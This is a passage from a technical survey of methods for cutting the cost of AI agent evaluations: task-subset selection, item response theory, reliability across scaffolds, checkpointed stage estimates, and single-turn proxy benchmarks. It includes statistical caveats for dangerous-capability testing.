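where β is now a constant instead of a task's difficulty. A new scaffold may change α by stretching the gaps between systems, or change β by raising all their scores. Either change spoils a prediction fitted to older scaffolds. But the order survives as long as α is positive and the errors for individual systems are smaller than the gaps between them.

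Even when a subset of tasks reproduces the full benchmark's ranking, some differences in that ranking may not be statistically established. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) compared 34 runs of SWE-bench Verified Mini, each covering the same 48 tasks. They could not tell statistically which run was better in 40.1% of the pairs.

Only tasks on which two runs disagree can separate them. If the runs are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. The same run would win five out of five 6.25% of the time, and six out of six 3.1% of the time. Meeting the usual 5% standard therefore takes at least six disagreements, all won by the same run, which means a gap of at least 12.5 percentage points on 48 tasks or 29 points on a subset of 21. A subset that small can't separate systems of similar ability, even though mid-range tasks tend to produce larger gaps.

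Ndzomga also correlates each subset with a full benchmark that contains the same runs. If a system got lucky on one of the selected tasks, both of its scores went up. Fresh runs of the subset would probably agree with the old full ranking a little less well.

### A procedure for using the filter

Ndzomga recommends four phases, numbered from zero:

0. *Cold start.* Collect full results from at least 5 to 10 systems and calculate each task's pass rate. About 15 systems are necessary for a stable choice.
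1. *Setup.* Keep the tasks with pass rates of 30% to 70%. If these are less than 10% of the benchmark, widen the band to 25–75% and then to 15–85%, where each task still has about half the maximum information.
2. *Ongoing use.* Run new systems on the selected tasks only, and report their ranks. If someone needs scores, report predicted full scores with a margin of error.
3. *Maintenance.* Keep the tasks fixed, but occasionally run the full benchmark. Choose new tasks if the rank correlation falls below 0.75. If reporting scores, refit the prediction every 5 to 10 systems.

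The limit of 0.75 is lenient, since the filter's rank correlation usually stays above 0.9. An evaluator can't calculate the rank correlation from a single full run either, so they need full results from several recent systems. They should also expect the selected tasks to depend on which systems were in the original group. Ndzomga found 21 mid-range tasks on SWE-bench Verified Mini, while Srinivasan and Menzies found 27 using a somewhat different set of runs.

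Ndzomga estimates that, at median prices, the filter saves between $10 per system on τ-bench Airline and $189 on Online Mind2Web. The cold start reduces the overall saving. An evaluator who runs 10 systems in full and the next 10 on 42% of the tasks saves only 29% across all 20.

These estimates are calculated as if every task cost the same, but Srinivasan and Menzies found that SWE-bench tasks with pass rates below 30% cost an average of $4.38 per attempt, compared with $2.59 for mid-range ones. The filter therefore cuts the cost by a larger percentage than it cuts the number of tasks. For the same reason, scaling up the cost of the mid-range tasks underestimates the cost of a full run, by 20.4% in this case.

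### The tasks that no system passes

The filter is risky in a test for dangerous capabilities because it drops the tasks that almost no system can do. Take the benchmark of 50 tasks again, and suppose that two new models each pass all the easy tasks and 18 of the 20 mid-range ones. One model fails all the hard tasks, while the other passes eight of them. Both score 90% on the filtered set, but their full scores are 56% and 72%. If the hard tasks represent the threat, the model that passes eight of them may be the first to have the dangerous capability, and the filtered test would not reveal it.

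Ndzomga doesn't recommend using the filter to support claims about absolute capability, and recommends a full run after a large jump in ability. But a developer often can't know that a jump has occurred until someone runs the hard tasks.

Item response theory suggests a better way to choose tasks for testing whether a system has reached a threshold. The evaluator should decide what level of ability would be dangerous and pick tasks that a system at that level would pass about half the time. Every current system may fail these tasks, in which case past results can't show exactly how hard they are, because any sufficiently high difficulty would fit the data. The evaluator would then have to estimate the difficulty another way, such as from how long the tasks take a skilled person.

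Running the hard tasks only on models that do well on the mid-range ones could save more than running fewer easy and mid-range tasks, but it assumes a single scale of ability. A model with an unusual mix of skills might pass a hard task after failing easier ones. Until someone has a good estimate of how often this happens, it is safer to run all the hard tasks on every new model and cut only easy and mid-range ones.

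### Predicting results without running the task

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) estimates a coding task's difficulty from its contents. A language model rates each task on 15 features, such as the specialist knowledge required and how easy the answer is to check. The model's input includes the problem description, the correct solution, the tests and the surrounding code. A regression converts the ratings into a difficulty estimate, and the Rasch formula uses that estimate to calculate each agent's chance of passing. The paper also tests numerical summaries of the task's text, alone and combined with the ratings.

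Ge and colleagues judge the predictions by AUC, the chance that a successful run gets a higher predicted probability of success than a failed one. Guessing gives 0.5. For new tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the combined method reached 0.84, compared with 0.72 for using each agent's average pass rate and about 0.95 for an IRT model that had seen all the results. Predictions for a new benchmark were much weaker. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, the best version reached 0.70, compared with 0.57 for a simple baseline and 0.91 for the model that had seen all the results. They describe such predictions as a coarse first estimate, which is too weak to replace the hard tasks in a danger test.

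The method can also predict how a new combination of a model and a scaffold will do. It splits the agent's ability into two parts:

θ = θ(model) + θ(scaffold)

If some agents have used a model and others have used a scaffold, we can use their results to predict how the two will perform together. On SWE-bench Verified, predictions for new combinations reached an AUC of 0.93. Most of this accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard, since predicting from each task's past pass rate alone gives an AUC of 0.85.

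The prediction can be the starting point for *adaptive testing*, in which software updates the ability estimate after every run and picks the most informative remaining task. Ge and colleagues tried this on 30 combinations. Before any runs, their prediction was as accurate as the estimate from about 10 randomly chosen tasks. By about 40 tasks, the methods were equally accurate. An evaluator who plans to run 40 tasks therefore gains little from adaptive testing, and may lose time because each choice must wait for the previous run to finish.

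The method doesn't work for a model or scaffold missing from the earlier results, so it can't be used on a new model that nobody has tested, which is the case that matters most for safety.

### Random selection for new and stronger systems

All the rules except random selection rely on new systems resembling old ones. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) includes a test in which this assumption fails, with questions chosen using only the weaker models in each dataset and then used to test the strongest 30%. Random selection beat every structured method except AIPW, which uses predictions to adjust the average of a random sample. AIPW's advantage over plain random selection was within the margin of error. When the new models resembled the old ones, random selection and AIPW both did considerably worse than the other structured methods.

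Srinivasan and Menzies cite a similar finding by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt that random sampling is a strong baseline, particularly for unseen systems. BestRand, the method in *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), had the greatest advantage when full results were available from only a few models. Methods that learn from past results caught up as they got more data. For a long agent evaluation, an evaluator may have full results from only a few models.

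Ndzomga's results don't contradict this, because the systems there arrived over a few months and improved gradually, so the old pass rates were still a good guide. An evaluator can use the filter to rank current agents, but should use a random or stratified sample plus all the hard tasks to estimate how well a much stronger model performs. The evaluator should then average each difficulty group separately and weight it by its share of the full benchmark, so that the extra hard tasks don't distort the score.

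### When another scaffold is worth more than another task

A larger sample of tasks doesn't help with every kind of uncertainty. *Generalizability theory* divides the variation in results into parts that come from the models, the tasks, the scaffolds and their combinations. It then estimates how far a ranking would hold up with different tasks and scaffolds of the same kind. Hardy and colleagues apply it to nearly 30,000 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and to a smaller second collection. For a ranking of models based on t tasks and s scaffolds, the reliability is

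R = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(residual)/(t × s)]

Each V is a variance. V(model) measures the lasting differences between models. V(model × task) is large if different models are good at different tasks, and V(model × scaffold) is large if different models suit different scaffolds. The residual contains everything else, including luck. The formula leaves out any benefit a scaffold gives equally to every model, because that doesn't change their ranking.

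As the number of tasks grows, the terms divided by t disappear, but the scaffold term remains. This puts a ceiling on reliability:

R(max) = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × scaffold)/s]

For example, suppose the variances are 1 for models, 0.5 for model × scaffold, 1 for model × task and 3.29 for the residual.

| Design | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks on one scaffold | 1 / (1 + 0.05 + 0.5 + 0.165) | 0.58 |
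| 50 tasks on one scaffold | 1 / (1 + 0.02 + 0.5 + 0.066) | 0.63 |
| Unlimited tasks on one scaffold | 1 / (1 + 0.5) | 0.67 |
| 25 tasks on each of two scaffolds | 1 / (1 + 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.066) | 0.74 |
| 10 tasks on each of five scaffolds | 1 / (1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.066) | 0.79 |

Cutting the number of tasks from 50 to 20 lowers reliability by only 0.05 here. Splitting the original 50 runs between two scaffolds raises reliability more than adding any number of tasks would.

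Real benchmarks show the same pattern. Hardy and colleagues estimate that the reliability of model rankings ranges from 0.15 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability by less than 0.10 on every benchmark. On Online Mind2Web, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

Rankings of complete systems were much more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. Someone who will deploy a model in a particular scaffold doesn't care which of the two deserves the credit, so differences between scaffolds count as part of what the test is measuring. In the example above, suppose the scaffolds themselves have a variance of 0.5 and scaffold × task has a variance of 1. The reliability for systems on 50 tasks is then

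(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / [(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) + (1 + 1 + 3.29)/50] ≈ 0.95

This explains how the filter could reach a mean rank correlation of 0.92 on Online Mind2Web, where the reliability for models is only 0.15. Ndzomga tested whether fewer tasks put the same model–scaffold pairs in the same order. The result doesn't show that the models would keep that order in another scaffold. The simple sum that Ge and colleagues use for ability also doesn't account for models that suit some scaffolds better than others. They warn that the sum may stop working as developers train models for specific scaffolds.

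Hardy and colleagues' figures are uncertain because each benchmark on the leaderboard has only two or three scaffolds. For Online Mind2Web, they estimate the agreement between two scaffolds' rankings of models at 0.15, with a 95% range of 0.004 to 0.58. They also find that scores are substantially less reliable than ranks on every benchmark, which matters for anyone comparing a score with a danger threshold.

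Spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks can also help. Hardy and colleagues project that this would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. Running about 14 tasks from each of the nine would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. Their estimates of model ability also agreed with rankings on four other benchmarks better than a simple average of scores did, although each comparison included only 6 to 20 models.

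This helps only if the evaluator wants to know how good a model is at agent tasks in general. Adding airline customer-service tasks would do little to improve a test of whether a model can break into a company network, but running that test in a second scaffold might still be worthwhile.

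## Splitting a long task into short stages

Running fewer tasks doesn't help much when a system almost never completes any of them. Suppose a task has four stages and a system passes each one 10% of the time. It completes the whole task once in 10,000 attempts on average, since 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. The chance of at least one success in n end-to-end runs is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 30,000 runs.

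The evaluator could instead start the system at each stage from a *checkpoint*, a prepared state in which the earlier stages are complete. Multiplying the four stages' pass rates then gives an estimate of the full success rate. With 100 runs per stage, or 400 short runs in all, the estimate has a standard error of about 64% of its value. Matching that precision would take about 24,000 end-to-end runs. The stage runs also show where the system gets stuck.

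### What the multiplication assumes

The chain rule of probability holds for any sequence of stages that must all succeed:

P(all) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁, S₂) × …

S₁ means success at stage 1, and P(S₂ | S₁) is the chance of passing stage 2 in runs that have already passed stage 1. If few runs get that far, the evaluator can't measure the later terms directly, so they substitute the pass rates from checkpoints, q₁ to qₙ. This gives the *product estimate*:

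P(expected) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Replacing a long task with short stages assumes that every successful run passes through the same stages in the same order. A programmer can usually fix three bugs in any of six orders, and a test that prescribes one order leaves out the other five.

Splitting a task into stages also assumes that the checkpoints are compatible with what the system would have produced itself. If a human wrote the code that stage 3 starts from, that code may be tidier than the system's own or follow a plan the system would not have chosen.

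Finally, the product assumes that the system can't recover from errors. A system that notices a stage 1 mistake during stage 3 and fixes it can still complete the task, but the product counts that run as a failure at stage 1.

Running each stage separately can also hide a cause of success that the stages share. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which one hidden factor decides every attempt. In the four-stage example, suppose the system finds a good approach in one run out of ten and then passes every stage, but otherwise passes none. Fresh runs at each stage would still show a 10% pass rate, and multiplying the four rates would still give one in 10,000, but the true success rate would be one in ten.

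With several tasks, the evaluator should multiply the stage pass rates within each task before averaging across tasks. If a system passes both stages of one task 90% of the time and both stages of another 10% of the time, its expected success rates are 81% and 1%, for an average of 41%. Averaging each stage across the two tasks first gives 50% per stage and a product of 25%.

### DeepMind's milestone and expert methods

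In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used stages, which they call milestones, to estimate very low success rates. They tested models on tasks related to self-proliferation, which is close to what AISI calls autonomous replication. If a model never completed a task, they used the *milestone method*. They gave the model a human-written solution to everything before a given milestone and ran it ten times from there.

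Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues recount that Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone of a four-milestone task called "Implement paper". From each model's 40 failures, Phuong and colleagues calculated, at the 97.5% level, that its chance of completing the whole task was below one in 2,700. Forty failed end-to-end runs would only have ruled out success rates above about 9% at the same level.

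If a model couldn't pass a milestone, an expert stepped in. In the *expert best-of-N method*, the model proposes N possible next actions, software sorts them from most to least probable, and the expert picks the first that would make progress. If the expert picks action number i, the method gives that step a probability of

1 / [i(i + 1)]

The first action on the list therefore counts as 1/2 and the third as 1/12. Multiplying the values from all the steps gives an estimate of how often the model would have succeeded alone.

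*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on ten tasks, mostly adapted from the GAIA benchmark. Each step in these tasks depends on the one before, which should suit the milestone method. GPT-4o attempted most of the tasks and GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted the easier ones, with 100 end-to-end runs per task and 100 runs per milestone. Runs on later milestones normally started from the model's own successful work on earlier ones.

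When an end-to-end run counted as a success only if it submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order, the milestone method did well: the true success rate fell inside its 97.5% interval on nine of the ten tasks. But someone worried about a dangerous capability cares whether the system reaches the goal by any route. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the milestone estimate was too low on all seven. On one task, a scavenger hunt through folders of puzzles, the method predicted a 39% success rate, but the model reached the right final answer in 79% of runs.

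The one miss under strict grading shows how much the checkpoint matters. The model completed this task in 1% of end-to-end runs, but the milestone estimate was 0.1%. Only seven of 100 runs had passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions that made the second milestone harder. When the team restarted the second milestone from a human-written solution, the estimate rose to 4.3%, about four times the end-to-end rate.

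The expert method did much worse. Its estimates were too low and correlated little with the true success rates. On a simple task, doubling a number repeatedly, which takes eight submissions, the model succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert method estimated 0.4%. The formula gives this figure when the expert takes the first suggestion eight times, since (1/2)⁸ ≈ 0.4%. As Højmark and colleagues explain, a step on which almost any suggestion would work should count as nearly 1, but the formula never gives more than 1/2. Adding easy steps to a task therefore makes the model look less capable.

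The team concluded that only end-to-end measurement was fit for critical decisions. This is reasonable for open-ended tasks, but the milestone method worked fairly well on tasks that really had only one path. The experiment also provides little evidence about very rare successes, which are the reason to use the method, because the model succeeded at least a quarter of the time on nine of the ten tasks when only the final answer counted.

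### What forty failures can rule out

The one-in-2,700 limit applies to a single attempt at the task, but a deployed system may try many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the record of 40 failures to calculate, at 97.5% confidence, how many tries at individual stages a system could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%.

The answer depends on what a failure erases. If every stage had a pass rate of 8.8%, 40 failures in a row would happen 2.5% of the time, so the record can't rule out rates up to that level. Suppose first that any failure sends the system back to the beginning. It then needs four successes in a row, which can start at B − 3 points in a series of B attempts. The chance of finishing is at most

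(B − 3) × 0.088⁴

and this reaches 1% at about 169 attempts. Now suppose that the system keeps every stage it has completed. Four successes anywhere in the series are enough, and the same record covers only 10 attempts.

The second case is often more realistic, because a system that has opened an account or written a working program usually still has it after a later step fails. An evaluator who reports only that a system failed every stage test leaves out which case applies, and that changes the answer by a factor of 17.

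Both figures also hold only if the pass rate from a checkpoint is at least as high as the system's chance of passing that stage in deployment, whatever happened earlier. The stage tests don't check this. According to earlier work that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite, without some such restriction on how successes at different stages can depend on each other, 40 failed stage runs support no stronger a claim than 40 failed end-to-end runs. The upper limit on the system's chance of completing the whole task would then go back up from one in 2,700 to about 9%.

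### Comparing the expected and observed rates

If a system sometimes completes the whole task, the evaluator can check the product estimate directly. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a measure called the *horizon residual*:

Γ = ln [P(expected) / P(observed)]

P(observed) is the success rate in end-to-end runs by the same model, with the same scaffold and tools. If the residual Γ is zero, the product equals P(observed). A positive Γ means the system did worse over the whole task than its stage results predicted, and a negative Γ means it did better.

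In their example, a coding agent has to make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when tested separately. The expected rate of completing all four is 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%. If the agent does so in only 10% of end-to-end runs, the residual is ln(0.41 / 0.10) ≈ 1.41, which means it succeeds about a quarter as often as expected.

Success can fall on longer tasks for three different reasons:

- *Compounding.* More stages give ordinary errors more chances to occur. This alone takes the agent from 80% on one repair to 41% on four, and the residual leaves it out because the product already includes it.
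- *Harder local work.* The later repairs may simply be more difficult. If the agent's separate pass rates were really 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%, the expected rate would be about 17% and the residual only 0.52. An evaluator who had measured the first repair and assumed that the rest were similar would have mistaken difficulty for a problem with long tasks.
- *Dependence on history.* Earlier work may make later work harder, for instance by leaving damaged code or filling the model's input with irrelevant text. This is what the residual is meant to detect, but a checkpoint that gives the system extra help or a bigger budget would produce a positive residual too.

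The residual can also be divided among the stages. If rᵢ is the pass rate at stage i in end-to-end runs that have got that far, then

Γ = ln(q₁/r₁) + ln(q₂/r₂) + … + ln(qₙ/rₙ)

A term of 0.6 for the third repair would mean that the agent's pass rate on that repair falls from 80% to about 44% in a continuous run. Damage from the first repair could still be the cause, if it only matters once the agent reaches the third.

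To find the cause, the evaluator has to change one thing at a time, for example by clearing the conversation between stages or replacing the agent's code with a correct version. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment in which Sinha and colleagues varied the number of errors in a model's earlier answers but kept the format and position of the next question the same. More errors led to lower accuracy, so accuracy depended on the content of the history and not only on its length.

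Patterns in ordinary runs are harder to interpret. In another benchmark that Peng and colleagues discuss, none of the 71 runs in which the agent shortened its own history partway through succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Shortening the history may have caused the failures, or struggling agents may just have produced longer histories. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs on tasks that they lengthened in controlled steps, and found that planning and memory failures became dominant as tasks grew. They based this finding on labels assigned after the runs, which describe the failures but don't prove what caused them.

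The residual can only be measured when some end-to-end runs succeed, which seriously limits its use in safety work. With 100 runs per stage and 100 end-to-end runs, the residual of 1.41 has a standard error of about 0.32, and the end-to-end runs account for nine-tenths of the variance. If no end-to-end run succeeds, the residual has no finite value. For the task that an agent completes once in 10,000 attempts, checking the product would take the same tens of thousands of runs that the stages were supposed to save. An evaluator can measure the residual on easier tasks and assume that it carries over to harder ones, but nobody has shown that it does.

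### When agents inherit their own work

Software projects are a natural place to test how earlier work affects later work, because each change becomes the starting point for the next. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 chains of related bugs, 304 bugs in all, from 54 Python projects. Nearly every chain has three bugs, in the order the human developers fixed them. In one condition, the agent started each bug with the developers' fixes for the earlier ones already in place. In another, it started from the code as its own earlier attempts had left it.

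Across seven models and three ways of managing the model's input, agents fixed an average of 58.9% of bugs when they started from clean states and 36.5% when they continued from their own earlier changes. The later bugs weren't harder in themselves. GPT-5.5's success rate from clean states rose from 61% on the first bug to 70% on the second and 76% on the third. When it continued from its own changes, its success rate fell from 63% on the first bug to 41% on the second and 28% on the third.

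Jin and colleagues also looked at 663 failures on second and third bugs in the simplest setup. In 318 of them, or 48%, the same system had fixed the same bug from a clean state. Where they could trace the problem to a particular file, the agent had usually changed too little earlier, leaving out something the later fix needed. Letting the agent keep its conversation from earlier bugs raised the average only to 36.9%, because remembering the earlier work didn't repair the code.

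It would be easy to conclude that multiplying clean-state results greatly overestimates success on a whole chain. The chain results don't support this. Agents fixed every bug in a chain 20.0% of the time from clean states and 17.0% of the time when they inherited their own work. Since the clean-state runs were separate, the 20.0% is in effect the product estimate, calculated within each chain and then averaged. The residual is therefore

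ln(20.0 / 17.0) ≈ 0.16

while the same calculation on the per-bug averages gives ln(58.9 / 36.5) ≈ 0.48. A gap of three percentage points on 100 chains may also be partly chance.

The two results differ because the agent's mistakes mostly harm the bugs that come after a failed fix, and a chain with a failed fix already counts as a failure. Clean-state tests therefore exaggerate how much useful work an agent will do in a long session, but on these short chains they predicted fairly well how often it would fix every bug. Longer chains might behave differently. Jin and colleagues also kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, could fix more than half of the bugs from clean states, so the success rates don't represent maintenance work in general.

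*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used larger stages, dividing the history of seven software projects into 98 milestones. Each milestone was a coherent set of changes, and the dataset recorded which milestones depended on which. Models scored over 80% when they started each milestone from the correct version of the project. When they had to keep building on their own version, the best score was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On one project, scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

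These figures are not success rates, so they can't go into the product or the residual. The score for a milestone gives partial credit by combining two quantities:

- Recall = required tests fixed / required tests
- Precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

The score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose an agent fixes eight of ten required tests and breaks two that used to pass. Its recall is 0.80, its precision is 0.82 and its score is 81%, although the milestone is not complete. If it breaks 40 old tests instead, its score drops to 30%. An average milestone has 6,218 old tests to preserve, so breaking less than 1% of them can greatly lower the score.

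Deng and colleagues found that the main problem was accumulating damage to existing functions, even as agents kept adding the required features at a nearly steady rate. When every test had to pass, the best system in the continuous setting completed only 13.37% of milestones, mostly early ones. A full evaluation costs about $500 with a model such as Claude Opus 4.5. Testing milestones separately to save money would miss the accumulated damage that the benchmark was built to measure.

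### Counting steps or requiring completion

Evaluators can also record stages within an end-to-end run, without restarting the system at each one. This saves no money on that run, but evaluators learn more from a failure. AISI does this with a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps in AISI's first tests and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

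The model completed an average of 22 steps, or 69% of the attack, but finished the whole attack in only three of ten runs (30%). Those three runs account for 96 of the 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps, just over half of the attack.

Treating 69% as the pass rate for a single step would also be wrong, because many of the missing steps were ones that a run never reached. Those steps don't show whether the model could have done them. With a 69% chance of passing each step, a model would complete all 32 about once in 160,000 attempts, but this model succeeded in three of ten. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the run, a 30% completion rate would require a pass rate of about 96% per step.

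Counting completed steps is most useful when no system can yet finish the whole task. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, so scoring only completion would have given every earlier model zero and developers no warning that models were getting closer. Yet AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models released from August 2024 to February 2026, reports that performance rose steadily as the models used more computing power.

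Completion is the better measure of whether a system can carry out the attack alone, but ten attempts don't measure it precisely. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the completion rate is about 7% to 65%. The 6 completions in 10 mentioned earlier came from a newer version of the same model, which AISI tested later. The rise from 3 to 6 probably reflects some improvement, but the two results are statistically compatible with no change.

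The right measure also depends on the threat model. If a skilled attacker could take over wherever the system gets stuck, a run that stops after 22 steps may already have done most of the harm. The evaluator would then want to know which steps remain and whether a person could do them. An average doesn't show this, and its value depends on how the evaluator groups the steps. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the 32 steps form nine milestones, and a run's share of the milestones may differ from its share of the steps.

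### When stage scores are too high or too low

Errors in a product estimate can go in either direction, and some have straightforward remedies.

| How the stage test differs from a full run | Product estimate | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint is cleaner than the system's own work | Too high | Start some stage runs from the system's own earlier successes |
| The instructions for a stage reveal what to do next | Too high | State only the final goal |
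| Each stage gets a generous budget of its own | Too high | Match the total budget of a full run |
| Partial credit counts as a pass rate | Too high | Count only complete stages |
| The system could reach the goal by another route | Too low | Grade full runs on the outcome alone |
| The system could retry or repair an earlier stage | Too low | Allow retries and model them explicitly |
| One hidden factor decides success at every stage | Too low | Run several stages in one attempt |
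| The checkpoint contains unusually poor work | Too low | Compare several checkpoints |

These errors can cancel. A system might lose as much from inheriting its own messy code as it gains from finding a second route, and the residual would be close to zero even though two assumptions were wrong. On a task with fewer routes, the same product estimate could be much too high. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the calculation with several reasonable sets of stages and checkpoints, and drawing a conclusion only if the residual has the same sign in all of them.

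For a rule-out test, an estimate that is too low is the more dangerous error because it can make a capable system look safe. The evaluator can avoid multiplying stage estimates if one stage meets the necessity condition, meaning that every route to the harm passes through it. Suppose a system fails that stage in all 100 runs, each starting from a checkpoint at least as favourable as any it would reach itself and allowing as many tries as a full run would. At 95% confidence, its pass rate at that stage is below about 3%, and so is its chance of completing the whole task in one run. This bound is far weaker than one in 10,000, but it doesn't depend on how the other stages combine.

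## Replacing agent runs with single-turn questions

A single-turn question needs only a prompt and an answer key, whereas even a short stage of an agent task needs a prepared environment, a scaffold and a model that can use them. Each question usually costs a cent or two, so the evaluator saves nearly all the expense but no longer sees what the model does after answering.

Some researchers write new questions from records of agent runs. Others search existing benchmarks for questions whose results correlate with agent scores, whether or not the questions look relevant.

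### Turning a recorded run into questions

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) provides questions for *base models*, which have learned to predict text from a huge collection of it but have not yet been trained to follow instructions. A base model usually can't carry out a long task, but its developer still wants to know how good an agent it could become, because changing a model's core abilities after this initial training is expensive and often works badly.

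The raw material is a *trajectory*, the record of what an agent planned, what it did and what came back at each step. Qin and colleagues kept only trajectories that ended in success. In one of their software examples, an agent is partway through fixing a reported fault. The question contains the report and every step so far, and the model has to pick the next plan from options such as these:

- run the script that reproduces the fault again, to see whether the fix has worked
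- change a function called estimate_type so that it returns the right integers
- check whether the changes affect any other tests.

The recorded agent reran the script, so that is the correct answer. The other two plans come from later steps of the same run. Both are sensible at some point, which makes them hard to rule out at a glance but also makes the answer key debatable. A careful programmer might well look at the other tests before rerunning the script, and would be marked wrong. People checked the items, but checking can't remove this problem entirely because many tasks have more than one good next step.

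On other items, the model must write the next command itself and gets credit only if its answer exactly matches the recorded command. This scoring can be very misleading. GLM-4.5 scored 0% on these items for bug fixing, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 27%. GLM-4.5 scored 43% on similar items about installing software, so a formatting habit is a more likely cause of the 0% than a complete inability to write commands.

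The finished benchmark has 3,727 questions on software engineering and 2,255 on *deep research*, in which an agent searches the web to answer a query or write a report.

### Writing the wrong answers

The wrong options largely determine what a multiple-choice question measures. In one research query, the agent must find which agrarian university was attended by the president elected in Abkhazia in 2025. The recorded agent found the winner's name, Badra Gunba, with its first search and then searched for his education. If a question shows the run only through the first search, the correct answer is the second search.

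A language model writes five wrong options for each such item, following rules that depend on the type of step. If the correct step is a search, a wrong option may open an irrelevant document, end the task early, repeat a search that has already worked, or jump ahead to a later part of the problem. It may also pair the right plan with the wrong search terms or a malformed command. The model must avoid wording that reveals an option is wrong, such as a remark that a document is irrelevant. It must also avoid steps as good as the recorded one, such as the same search in slightly different words.

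For software installation, Qin and colleagues took the correct steps from a project's own instructions and had a language model make wrong versions by changing the order, leaving out an essential step or adding a harmful one. For bug fixes, the wrong options are patches that language models wrote and that failed their tests. These are the most trustworthy wrong answers in the benchmark, because test results show they are wrong and no one has to rely on opinion.

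The bug-finding items work less well. The model has to choose the faulty lines from four passages of the same file, and the three wrong passages overlap with the right one. The 14 base models scored between 22% and 34%, and guessing would give 25%. With 283 items, the standard error is about 2.6 points, so 12 of the 14 were within two standard errors of guessing. Kimi K2, one of the two exceptions, scored 34% on these items but picked the correct patch 66% of the time. A model that recognises the right repair presumably has some idea where the fault is, so the bug-finding items may mostly test whether it can judge where a passage should begin and end.

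### How well the questions predict agent scores

Qin and colleagues tested whether the questions are predictive by comparing each base model's score on them with the SWE-bench Verified score of the finished model built from it. They made the same comparison for three general benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and EvalPlus (short programming exercises).

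The general benchmarks were poor predictors of agent benchmark scores. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K, where DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 scored above 92, yet all three did about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. Across a wider set of general and agent benchmarks, most correlations were negative. APTBench scores, by contrast, had a strong positive correlation with SWE-bench Verified scores.

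This is encouraging, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Four models in the general-benchmark comparison, including Qwen3-235B, are missing from the APTBench one because their developers never released the base versions. Qwen3-235B had the highest MMLU score but did worse than many others on Terminal-Bench, and it's unclear whether APTBench would have predicted its performance any better. The bug-fixing questions also draw on SWE-bench, so they share some material with the target.

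The correlation is also weak evidence of which skills matter. The research questions, which involve searching the web, also correlated strongly with SWE-bench Verified, which involves repairing code. Both may reflect a model's general capability. The correlations became stronger when Qin and colleagues removed the items with very long inputs, including the next-plan and next-command items for bug fixing, which come closest to what an agent does in the middle of a task. They attribute this to some base models handling long inputs badly. If so, the items that most resemble agent work were partly measuring how well a model handles long inputs.

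### Selecting questions from existing benchmarks

Song and colleagues' method, PACE, searches 19 existing benchmarks for 100 questions that together predict a model's score on one agentic benchmark. The 19 benchmarks cover skills such as programming, planning, following instructions and interpreting images.

The method starts with a table, X, with a row for each of 14 models and a column for each of 44,238 questions. Each entry is the model's score on that question, from 0 to 1. A separate list gives each model's score on the target evaluation. Models with known scores on both the questions and the target evaluation are called *calibration models*.

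Next comes *relevance*. For question i, this is the absolute value of the rank correlation between the models' scores on the question and their scores on the target:

relevance = |ρᵢ|

A question that the best agents get right and the worst get wrong has high relevance. A question with the opposite pattern does too, because the absolute value discards the sign.

With so few models, some questions will have high relevance by luck. Suppose there are 13 models and that six of them, picked at random, pass each question. There are 1,716 ways to pick six models from 13, so only the six best agents would pass about 26 of the 44,238 questions, and only the six worst would pass about another 26.

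Song and colleagues therefore also calculate each question's *leverage*, which doesn't depend on the target. They use singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a large table into a few underlying patterns:

X ≈ UΣVᵀ

Here U describes how strongly each model shows each pattern, Σ gives the size of the patterns, and V describes how much each question contributes to them. If vᵢ₁, vᵢ₂ and so on are the contributions of question i, its leverage is

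hᵢ = vᵢ₁² + vᵢ₂² + …

A question has high leverage when it adds information the others don't. Suppose each model's score is the same across the first nine of ten questions, and scores on the tenth follow an unrelated (orthogonal) pattern across models. If the decomposition keeps both patterns, each of the first nine questions has a leverage of 1/9 and the tenth has a leverage of 1.

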